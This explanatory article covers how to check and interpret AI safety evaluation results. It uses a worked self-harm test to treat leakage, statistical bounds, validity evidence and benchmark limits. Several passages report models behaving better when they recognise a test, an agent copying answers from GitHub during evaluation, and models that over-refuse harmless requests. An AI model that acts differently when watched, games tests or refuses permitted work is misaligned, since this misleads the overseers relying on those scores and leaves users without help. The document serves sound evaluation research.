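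Evaluators can also over-tune their instructions by adjusting them on the same items they use for the final score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no overlap. It also advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a large discrepancy may mean the company hosting the model is running a compressed or misconfigured version.

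The network's guide is mostly about capabilities. It excludes agents, deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, and tests of propensity, which is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The self-harm evaluation is a propensity test. The advice on graders and logs carries over to it easily, but the advice on elicitation does not, because the developer wants to know how the chatbot ordinarily answers, not what it could say if coaxed. For such a test, giving the model a fair chance means running it with the instructions, settings and safeguards that the specification calls for.

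### Did the test items leak?

If a model's training data included the test items, its score may reflect memory. OpenAI began to suspect this of SWE-bench Verified after GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. To check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds per problem. All three reproduced the original solution or the exact wording of the description for some problems.

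Agents can also look up answers during the test. Dan and colleagues report that one model copied the reference solution from the code-sharing site GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

In a test of dangerous capability, leaks like these would exaggerate the danger. In a test of refusals they could understate it, because a model trained on the exact requests may have learned to refuse those and still answer similar ones. Testers can check for leaks by writing new requests of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the old and new sets.

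Keeping the items secret is a more lasting solution. NIST planned to begin testing models in summer 2026 on data that developers cannot see, in a voluntary programme called AITE. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the agency warned against reading too much into early results, because the programme starts with few datasets and tasks. Secrecy also makes verification harder, because outsiders found many of the faults described above by reading the tasks. Whoever keeps a test secret therefore has to arrange its audits too.

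### Do reruns agree?

The last check is to run the evaluation again. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study that ran 14 models five times on each task and found that the same agent often produced different outcomes under the same conditions. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words, because providers process requests in batches, which can affect the output.

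The Princeton researchers recommend reporting how results on each task vary between runs, as well as the average. Two models can have the same score although one fails the same tasks every time and the other fails different ones in each run. A developer can work on the first model's known weaknesses but has much less information about what to fix in the second. A rerun can also turn a pass into a fail when the score is close to the threshold. This variation is separate from the sampling error that comes from using a limited number of items.

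However, agreement between runs is weak evidence that the score is right. A program that drops certain failures will probably drop them every time, and a grader that misses a certain kind of harm will keep missing it.

These checks also cannot show that the specification is the right one. The International Network warns that deciding to automate grading can lead evaluators to measure properties that are easy to score automatically, at the expense of the one they care about. Even if the self-harm evaluation passed every check, it would still test only single messages.

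## What does a passing result establish?

Suppose the testers in the self-harm example have checked everything they can and found that the logs are complete, the requests are sound, and clinicians agree with the grader's labels. The developer can then claim to have verified that this version of the model, in this configuration, met the evaluation's requirement of at most 10 harmful answers to these 1,000 requests.

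Every part of the claim limits its scope. If the developer retrains the model, the result applies only to the old version. The configuration includes the instructions, the temperature and the amount of reasoning the model does before answering. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on or off, and to justify the choice, since a model that passes with its filters running may fail without them. Meeting the threshold also doesn't show that 1% was a sensible limit.

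Yu and colleagues recommend calling such a score an "observed frequency" and reserving "probability" for estimates that testers have calibrated against real use. They also want designers to state which risks a benchmark leaves out. Only 34% of the benchmarks they reviewed do this explicitly.

### Is the model's failure rate really below 1%?

If the requirement concerns only these 1,000 answers, the result meets it because 8 is less than 10, and there is nothing to estimate. But the developer presumably cares about the underlying rate, which is the share of answers the testers would find harmful if they kept drawing similar requests forever. The score of 0.8% is an estimate of that rate, and it could be too low by chance.

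Statisticians have had a standard way to put an upper bound on such a rate since Clopper and Pearson published one in 1934. We look for the rate p at which a result this good, or better, would occur only 5% of the time:

P(8 or fewer failures in 1,000, given p) = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 1.44%. The developer's result is therefore compatible with an underlying rate of about 1.4%, which is above the limit. (The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of evaluations. It is not the probability that this particular model's rate is below 1.44%.)

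| Harmful answers in 1,000 | Observed rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.91% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 1.44% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

With 1,000 requests, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% only if 4 or fewer answers were harmful. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is above 1% would take at least 16 harmful answers. A result from 5 to 15 would establish neither. If the observed rate stayed at 0.8%, the testers would need about 7,000 requests to bring the upper bound below 1%.

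A model with a true rate of 1.2% would still pass about one time in three. If its developer ran the evaluation on three fresh sets of 1,000 requests and reported only the best result, the model would pass about 72% of the time. Readers therefore need to know how many times the developer ran the evaluation to interpret a passing result.

### The rule of three

Now suppose the model gave no harmful answers at all. If its true rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

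(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 1,000 requests, it gives an upper bound of 0.3%.

Even a low failure rate can produce many harmful answers when a model has many users. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. At a rate of 0.3%, 10 million conversations like those in the test would produce about 30,000 harmful answers. A perfect score doesn't rule out that many failures, though the real number could be zero. The paper also points out that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures when they have many users.

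Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In an AI evaluation, thoroughness depends on the grader. If the grader catches only 60% of harmful answers and flags none in 1,000, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.5%, compared with 0.3% for a grader that catches them all.

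The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drugs. If only 100 of the 1,000 requests concern eating disorders, a clean result on those gives an upper bound of 3%, ten times the bound for the whole set. The same paper warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Anyone who quotes 3/n should therefore present it as an upper bound, not an estimate.

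Testing alone can almost never show that a catastrophic failure is extremely rare. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits Littlewood and Strigini with making this point about very small failure probabilities in 1993. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10 million conversations, testers would need about 30 million conversations without one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

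Testers may also want to know how likely the next input is to reveal a failure they have not seen before. In the method from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), testers draw inputs one at a time, update an upper bound on this probability, and stop when the bound falls below a limit they set in advance. With high probability, the true value never exceeds the bound during testing, so testers can check the bound after every input without invalidating it, which an ordinary confidence bound does not allow.

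No fixed number of tests can replace this method for every model. Without assumptions about the inputs, a bound calculated before seeing the results would have to be 100%, because there might always be a long tail of rare failures. The method also assumes that the inputs come from the evaluation's own distribution. If that distribution contains only single messages, the bound covers only new failures on single messages.

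### These requests, or requests like them?

The calculations so far treat the 1,000 requests as a random sample from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Testers often confuse the two. The distinction also applies to failure rates.

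Suppose the model has its own chance of failing each request, which we can call pᵢ for request i. The benchmark rate is the average of pᵢ over the 1,000 requests, while the generalized rate, μ, is the average over the whole population. If the testers collect K answers to each of n requests, the variance of the score as an estimate of μ has two parts:

variance = Var(pᵢ)/n + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(nK)

The first part comes from the choice of requests, and the second from variation in the model's answers to the same request. Collecting more answers to each request shrinks only the second part.

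Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to the same 8 requests every time and never fails the other 992. Its benchmark rate is then exactly 0.8%, and it would pass every time the testers reran the evaluation. But a different 1,000 requests might have included 14 that the model always fails, so the upper bound on the generalized rate is still 1.44%.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication, explains that the intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy because they account for the selection of questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The announcement also compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. A developer who saw only that average would miss a difference in how the models performed. On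 word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical validity, they were less consistent on each question, but their accuracy varied less from question to question.

Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It gives narrower intervals than simple averaging but requires more assumptions about the data.

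A developer deciding on a release needs the generalized rate, since users won't send the exact requests in the test. Estimating it properly requires requests that represent the wider population, but test writers rarely sample requests at random. Suppose they wrote 50 templates and made 20 versions of each by changing names and details. If the model always treats the versions of a template alike, the test effectively has only 50 independent requests. A result with no failures would then give an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent requests would give.

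### What a pass leaves out

Testing more single-message requests makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't show how the system behaves in long conversations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes the step from a score to the deployment conditions as "logically prior" to statistical questions such as the width of a confidence interval. The developer needs to know what quantity the interval estimates.

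We can split the gap between the test and real use into parts. Start with four rates, all per conversation in which someone raises self-harm:

- M is the failure rate that the evaluation measures.
- A is the failure rate on the same inputs and the same system if the model did not treat them as a test.
- B is the rate at which the same grader would find failures in real conversations with the finished chatbot.
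- H is the rate at which conversations lead to real harm.

The harm rate in use is then:

H = M + (A − M) + (B − A) + (H − B)

The harm rate is the measured rate, plus the change if the model did not treat the input as a test, plus the change from different inputs and systems, plus the gap between graded failure and real harm. A and B are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave H. The equation is true for any rates, and it does not show how large any term is.

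Here are two invented chatbots that both pass with a measured rate of 0.8%.

| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Change if the model did not treat the input as a test | +0.3 points | 0 |
| Change from different inputs and systems | −0.6 points | +1.7 points |
| Gap between graded failure and real harm | −0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| **Harm rate in use** | **0.1%** | **3.0%** |

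The first model behaves slightly better when its input looks like a test, but the finished chatbot has a filter that stops many harmful answers, and users ignore most of the rest. The second has no such filter, and its answers get worse in long conversations. It also harms some users without giving any single answer that the grader would flag, for example by discouraging them over several weeks from seeing a doctor. The evaluation gives both chatbots the same score, although the first is probably much safer than the developer thinks and the second causes serious harm.

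Verification does not limit the last three terms, A, B and H, beyond the fact that a rate must lie between 0% and 100%. The testers' records could be complete, correct and identical for both chatbots, because they all come from the test. To estimate these terms, the developer needs evidence about how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, what people send to the finished chatbot, and what happens to those people afterwards.

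Evidence suggests that all three terms matter in practice. For instance, Williams and colleagues found that a model could identify nearly all transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, and they recorded forecasting errors from changed inputs and from differences between simulated and real systems. These errors can run in opposite directions and partly cancel. A test score can therefore closely match the rate in use even when the separate terms are large, and the errors may no longer cancel in the next version of the model.

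The sizes of the two middle terms also depend on the order of the steps. If we changed the inputs before removing the model's suspicion of a test, each step might have a different effect, because some inputs may seem more like tests than others. The total would stay the same. A developer who wants to measure the terms separately should therefore choose the order before starting.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk and adding a safety margin. The margin is sensible, but the failure rate can exceed the deployment risk. Chatbot 1 has a lower harm rate in use than in the test, and this could easily happen when an evaluation consists of unusually hard requests.

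### What happens when we count how often people ask?

One part of the third term is simple enough to work out. A benchmark may contain equal numbers of requests about violence and self-harm, although users ask about one far more often than the other. Yu and colleagues correct for this with a formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of a category's test requests that the model declines. Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. The refusal rates are for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and come from the AIR 2024 benchmark. The prevalences come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

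The model refused 97.8% of the self-harm test requests, and self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real queries. The calibrated frequency is therefore 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or about 11 in a million queries of all kinds.

Two of the four results printed in Yu and colleagues' table do not follow from their formula. The last column below recalculates all four.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recalculated result |
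|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | **0.0115** | **0.0015** |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | **0.0012** | **0.0090** |

Swapping the two prevalences in the formula gives the printed figures for violence and sexual content. The paper's appendix confirms the prevalences in the table and describes sexual content as the category with the higher calibrated frequency, so the mistake is in the printed results. It reverses which category has more unrefused requests. In 10 million queries, the corrected figures imply about 15,000 for violence and 90,000 for sexual content, while the printed ones imply 115,000 and 12,000.

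The correction supports their main argument. The calibrated frequencies for self-harm and sexual content differ by a factor of about 800, although the refusal rates, 97.8% and 84.8%, look fairly similar. A developer who compared only refusal rates would have a poor idea of which failures its users will meet most often.

Prevalence also affects how to read the 30,000 failures allowed by a perfect score on the self-harm test. That figure assumed 10 million conversations about self-harm. If such conversations were 0.05% of the total, as in WildChat, 10 million conversations of all kinds would include only 5,000 of them, and the upper bound would be 15 failures. The bound would reach 30,000 only after 20 billion conversations. Both figures are correct for their own denominators, so a developer who quotes one should say whether it is based on all conversations or only those about self-harm.

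The weighting adjusts the mix of categories but relies on the test requests within each category resembling real ones. It also counts every answer that is not a refusal as exposure to harm, although a sympathetic reply to someone who mentions self-harm may be what that person needs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and present the method as a rough guide to relative risks.

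The frequency of failures also doesn't measure their severity. One dangerous answer about suicide may matter more than hundreds of unwanted sexual stories. Yu and colleagues show how a developer might include consequences by estimating an annual cost in one copyright example. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on a benchmark called HarmBench by the share of relevant queries (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), the number of queries a year (about 3.6 million) and a typical award of $31,591. The result is roughly $10,000 a year.

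Only the first of those five numbers comes from a safety evaluation. For the second, Yu and colleagues had to use the share of all queries that resemble attempts to bypass safeguards, because they had no reliable figure for those about copyright. The answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the calculation makes its assumptions visible. A developer who concludes from a low benchmark score alone that the risk is low makes similar assumptions without stating them.

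### Why one failure can prove more than a pass

If a model gives detailed instructions for self-harm even once during a test, the developer knows that it can do so, no matter how many good answers it also gives. But a pass cannot prove that the behaviour is absent, even if the testers saw no failures.

Somebody should first read the transcript to confirm that the one failure is real. A confirmed failure shows that the behaviour is possible in the tested configuration, not that it is common. Twelve failures in 1,000 would put the self-harm model over its limit, but would not establish with 95% confidence that its underlying failure rate is above 1%.

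The asymmetry is greater in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is a pass and depends on how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it also describes how testers elicited the capability. It cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that elicitation made a much larger difference than model version on certain agent tasks.

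A test result can depend on the computing budget. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap the number an agent may use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones" that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Testers who set the cap at 10 million would have recorded only failures and might have concluded that the models lacked the ability. A cap also cuts off the longest tasks first, and in hacking these may well be the most important.

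Raising the cap on computing does not settle what a model can do. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with 7. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used, so each tenfold increase in budget brought a similar gain. The researchers saw no plateau, so testers have no obvious point at which to conclude that more computing would not help.

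*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes average from best-case performance. Testers need many samples to estimate an average. To find out the most an agent can do, they may learn more from a few tasks with generous resources, including a person who helps the agent past obstacles unrelated to the capability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. The self-harm evaluation therefore needs more requests, whereas a hacking evaluation may need more effort on each task.

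Even a small chance of success per attempt can become a large one over many attempts. Suppose an agent fails a hacking task 1,000 times in a row. By the rule of three, its chance of success on each attempt could still be 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who can make another 1,000 independent attempts without consequences would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failed attempt alerts the target and ends the attack, the chance stays at 0.3%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* argues more generally that a record without successes lets us bound the risk of a whole campaign only if we have a model of the consequences of failure.

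A low score still has value. If skilled testers spend weeks on a model, give it good tools and a large budget, and still cannot get it to carry out an attack, their failure is much better evidence than a failure after an afternoon's work with default settings. But they can claim only that they did not succeed with those tools, that budget and that number of attempts. A developer who reports only "the model passed" leaves out the information readers need to judge how thorough the testing was.

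## What evidence would show that an evaluation measures the harm that matters?

The developer still needs evidence linking the score on 1,000 single messages to harm among people in distress. Psychologists and teachers have long faced a similar problem with exams, which they use to judge things nobody can observe directly, such as reading ability. They distinguish several kinds of evidence for validity, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies five of them to AI.

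| Kind of evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the important forms of the harm? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? |
| Criterion | Does the score track an independent outcome? |
| Construct | Does the score agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent evidence) and differ from measures of other things (discriminant evidence)? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? |

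### Start with the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues begin with the claim someone wants to make. They ask whether it is about a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot, and whether the testers measured the subject of the claim or something else. The further the claim is from the measurement, the more evidence it needs.

Here are three claims that the developer might base on the score of 0.8%.

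| Claim | What it is about | Evidence it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely gives harmful answers to single messages about self-harm. | The criterion that the testers measured | Content, external |
| The finished chatbot gives harmful answers in fewer than 1% of long conversations about self-harm. | A different criterion | Content, external, criterion |
| The chatbot is safe for people in distress. | A construct | All five |

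Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, reduces the method to asking what someone claims, what they tested and whether the two match. The brief and the paper mostly discuss claims about capability, such as whether a high score on graduate-level science questions shows that a model can reason. Stanford HAI notes that the method also applies to claims about risk.

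The second claim, about long conversations, probably matters most for the release. It is more useful than the first and, unlike the third, specific enough to disprove.

### Does the test cover the important forms of the harm?

A test can leave out part of the harm or include unrelated things. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second problem, in which some items in stereotyping benchmarks are true statements, such as that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim. If a model rates a true statement as more likely than a false one, that isn't evidence that it stereotypes anyone.

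Missing test items are harder to spot. For the claim about long conversations, the developer could ask clinicians and people who have harmed themselves to list the ways a chatbot can do damage, then count how many test items address each one. The list might include giving instructions, missing an indirect hint, and gradually discouraging someone from seeking help. The 1,000 single messages could cover the first two, but not the third.

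Yu and colleagues looked at coverage in their review of 210 safety benchmarks. They searched a preprint library and machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences for papers that mentioned "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They coded the benchmarks in batches and stopped at 210 because they had found no new patterns after the 160th benchmark. The sample was not random, and they describe their counts as indicative.

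Of the benchmarks studied, 170 (81%) test only for risks that the designers had defined in advance, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of risk, such as new ways around a model's safeguards. Only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Just 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or standard, so for most benchmarks an outsider has no agreed list to check coverage against.

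A benchmark in the 81% can be an excellent test for a known risk, and testers need fixed prompts to compare models fairly. But a developer that runs 20 such tests still has little evidence about harms that none of the designers thought of.

Coverage can also be poor within the risks a benchmark addresses. Most of these benchmarks rely on single messages, which leave out harms that develop over a conversation, and on pass-or-fail rates, which treat mild and severe failures alike. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the levels in 14 of those.

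*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* examines coverage in more detail but for far fewer benchmarks. Two trained coders read the documentation of ten alignment benchmarks and one benchmark for automated graders. They scored each 0, 1 or 2 on eight aspects of how an AI system works with its users, where 2 means the benchmark explicitly measures that aspect. They agreed on 92% of the scores. Four of the benchmarks focus on interaction, and the last column shows which of those four received a 2.

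| Aspect | Meaning | Explicitly measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Specification handling | The model clarifies vague requests | Rifts |
| Process steerability | Users can control how it reaches an answer | None |
| Verification support | It helps users check its answer | None |
| Retention | It remembers what users said earlier | CURATe, τ-bench, Common Ground |
| Grounding | It maintains a shared understanding with users | Rifts, Common Ground |
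| Repair burden | Users and model share the work of fixing misunderstandings | Common Ground |
| Personalisation | It takes account of the particular user | CURATe |
| Workflow realism | The task includes realistic rules and responsibilities | τ-bench |

The eight aspects come from the paper's own theory of what matters in deployment, and someone with a different theory might not choose the same ones. Most of these benchmarks had narrower aims, so a zero isn't necessarily a fault in the benchmark, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the benchmark score to claim that a deployed system is aligned.

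The audit also shows that realistic data does not guarantee good coverage. Chatbot Arena, in which people chat with two models and vote for the better one, scored a 1 on four of the eight aspects. Arena-Hard consists of prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, but it scored a 1 on only one of those four. The self-harm evaluation could lose coverage in the same way if the testers took real conversations and used only the first message of each.

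### Does the result hold in other settings?

External evidence comes from changing the conditions and measuring again. To test the claim about long conversations, the testers could make the same requests after 5, 20 and 50 earlier messages, in several languages and with the chatbot's real instructions. If the rate of harmful answers stayed near 0.8%, the claim would become more plausible. If it rose to 3% after 50 messages, the developer would know that the original result does not apply to conversations of that length.

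Instructions that work for one model may do nothing for another. In a second study, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* compared 180 transcripts from three leading models under four sets of instructions. The coders did not know which instructions had produced each transcript. Explicit instructions to help users check the answers raised one model's score for verification support to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. A developer that replaces the model inside its chatbot therefore cannot assume the old instructions will still protect users.

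### Does the score track an independent outcome?

Yu and colleagues call a safety score a proxy of a proxy. Designers first replace the harm with a set of test scenarios, then replace the model's behaviour in those scenarios with a number. Criterion evidence comes from comparing that number directly with something closer to the harm.

The developer could take ten chatbots with different scores on the 1,000 messages and have clinicians who don't know the scores read a random sample of long conversations with each. If the chatbots with worse scores also gave more harmful answers in conversation, the developer would have concurrent evidence, meaning that two measures taken at about the same time agree. If the scores predicted what clinicians found months later, the evidence would be predictive.

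The clinicians' judgement has to be independent of the test. If the same automated grader marked both the single messages and the conversations, it would miss the same problems in both, and the agreement would look better than it is. The ten chatbots' scores also need to differ enough. If they all fell between 0.7% and 0.9%, even a good test would correlate only weakly with any other measure.

A strong correlation would still not support the developer's claim on its own. Three chatbots could score 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.8% on the single messages but give harmful answers in 2%, 5% and 8% of long conversations. The correlation would be perfect and all three would pass the test, but none would meet the 1% limit in conversation. The developer needs to know what score corresponds to an acceptable rate, as well as which chatbot is better. Similarly, Yu and colleagues note that halving a model's toxicity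 score does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which gives an indication of how often designers provide any evidence of validity. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini removed unsuitable ones, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then screened these and coded the 445 that qualified.

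They found that 78.2% of the papers define what the benchmark is supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. Alignment benchmarks often have this problem, since people disagree about what "harmlessness" means. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

About half of the papers (53.4%) offer some evidence of validity, a generous figure because it includes papers that merely suggest their design captures users' intentions better. Fewer offer more specific evidence, with 31.2% comparing the benchmark with a more realistic setting and 35.2% comparing it with other benchmarks of similar things. The reviewers' agreement on a sample of 46 papers was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so small differences between these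 percentages mean little. Most of the benchmarks measure capabilities, so the figures for safety benchmarks alone could be higher or lower.

### Does the score measure safety or something else?

Two tests that measure the same kind of harm should usually rank models in a similar order. If a safety test ranks models in the same order as a mathematics test, it may not measure safety at all.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for many popular safety benchmarks. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks on a common scale. As each model's capability score, they used the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that differed most between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.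 This correlation is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed and near 0 if they are unrelated. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a good score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
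| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA looked much like capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

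The correlation shows that the score can't separate the effect of safety work from the effect of a better model. The high-scoring models may still have been safer, since more capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods, and a good test of truthfulness should detect that. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

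A larger test two years later had more complicated results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks that barely distinguished between models and four with formatting problems, then grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each was supposed to measure. Scores on capability benchmarks correlated fairly well with one another, even across concepts such as knowledge and reasoning. Scores on safety benchmarks often correlated poorly even within one concept. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

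BBQ is a widely used test for bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. Ren and colleagues found that the correlation with capability was 0.77 for questions whose text settles the answer and −0.37 for ambiguous ones, so it matters which questions a company reports.

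Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format also predicted agreement, about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. When Desai and colleagues divided the benchmarks only by whether a language model graded them, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. A developer comparing its self-harm evaluation with another should therefore choose one with a different format and a different grader. Otherwise the two may agree because they are scored the same way, not because they measure the same harm.

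Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement between tests as proof that the tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several separate problems, and two good tests of different problems need not agree. If so, the individual benchmarks may still be sound, but a developer has less reason to report a single score for "bias" or "safety".

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows the same difficulty in tests for AI agents. The study found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, the safest model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that came second to last on graduate-level science questions. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so the model may have looked safe partly because it was not capable enough to finish the tasks, which is the reverse of the problem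 with TruthfulQA.

Another of the benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of π and a recall of 1, which gives:

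F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this useless strategy scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also found some good convergent evidence. After they adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests used OpenAI graders, but the correlation fell only to 0.67 when the researchers substituted refusal rates judged by Google's Gemini. This evidence comes from 19 models, and the 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Small samples can mislead here. The correlation between AgentHarm and one R-Judge measure was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18.

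### What happens when people act on the score?

Consequential evidence is evidence about the effects of using an evaluation. For example, if the developer releases only models that pass, its engineers have a reason to make the model refuse anything that mentions suicide. The score would improve, but the model would also refuse people who wanted to talk about a friend's suicide.

Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model also refuses harmless requests. A developer who chose models by the first score alone would tend to pick overcautious ones. The developer could check for this by adding several hundred harmless messages about grief, depression and past self-harm to the evaluation and reporting how many the model refuses to answer.

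Regulators also act on scores. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act mentions benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and so carry extra duties. If those benchmarks measure the wrong thing, the duties may fall on the wrong models. Theorists who treat validity as a property of the test would call this a policy question, not a validity question, but the developer faces the consequences either way.

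### When is an unvalidated proxy good enough?

Few developers could collect all this evidence for every evaluation. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that developers needn't discard imperfect evaluations, because a flawed measurement can still support a narrower claim. One such claim is that something has changed. A bathroom scale that reads 3 kg too high can't be trusted to check luggage against a weight limit, but it can still show whether someone has gained weight.

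The same reasoning applies to two versions of a chatbot. As before, M is the measured failure rate and H the harm rate. If G is the whole gap between them, the change from version 1 to version 2 is:

H₂ − H₁ = (M₂ − M₁) + (G₂ − G₁)

If the gap between the score and the actual harm stays the same from one version of an AI system to the next, the change in the score equals the change in harm, even if nobody knows how large the gap is. A constant gap is most plausible when the versions differ only slightly, the same kinds of people use them in the same way, and the testers keep the requests, grader and settings fixed.

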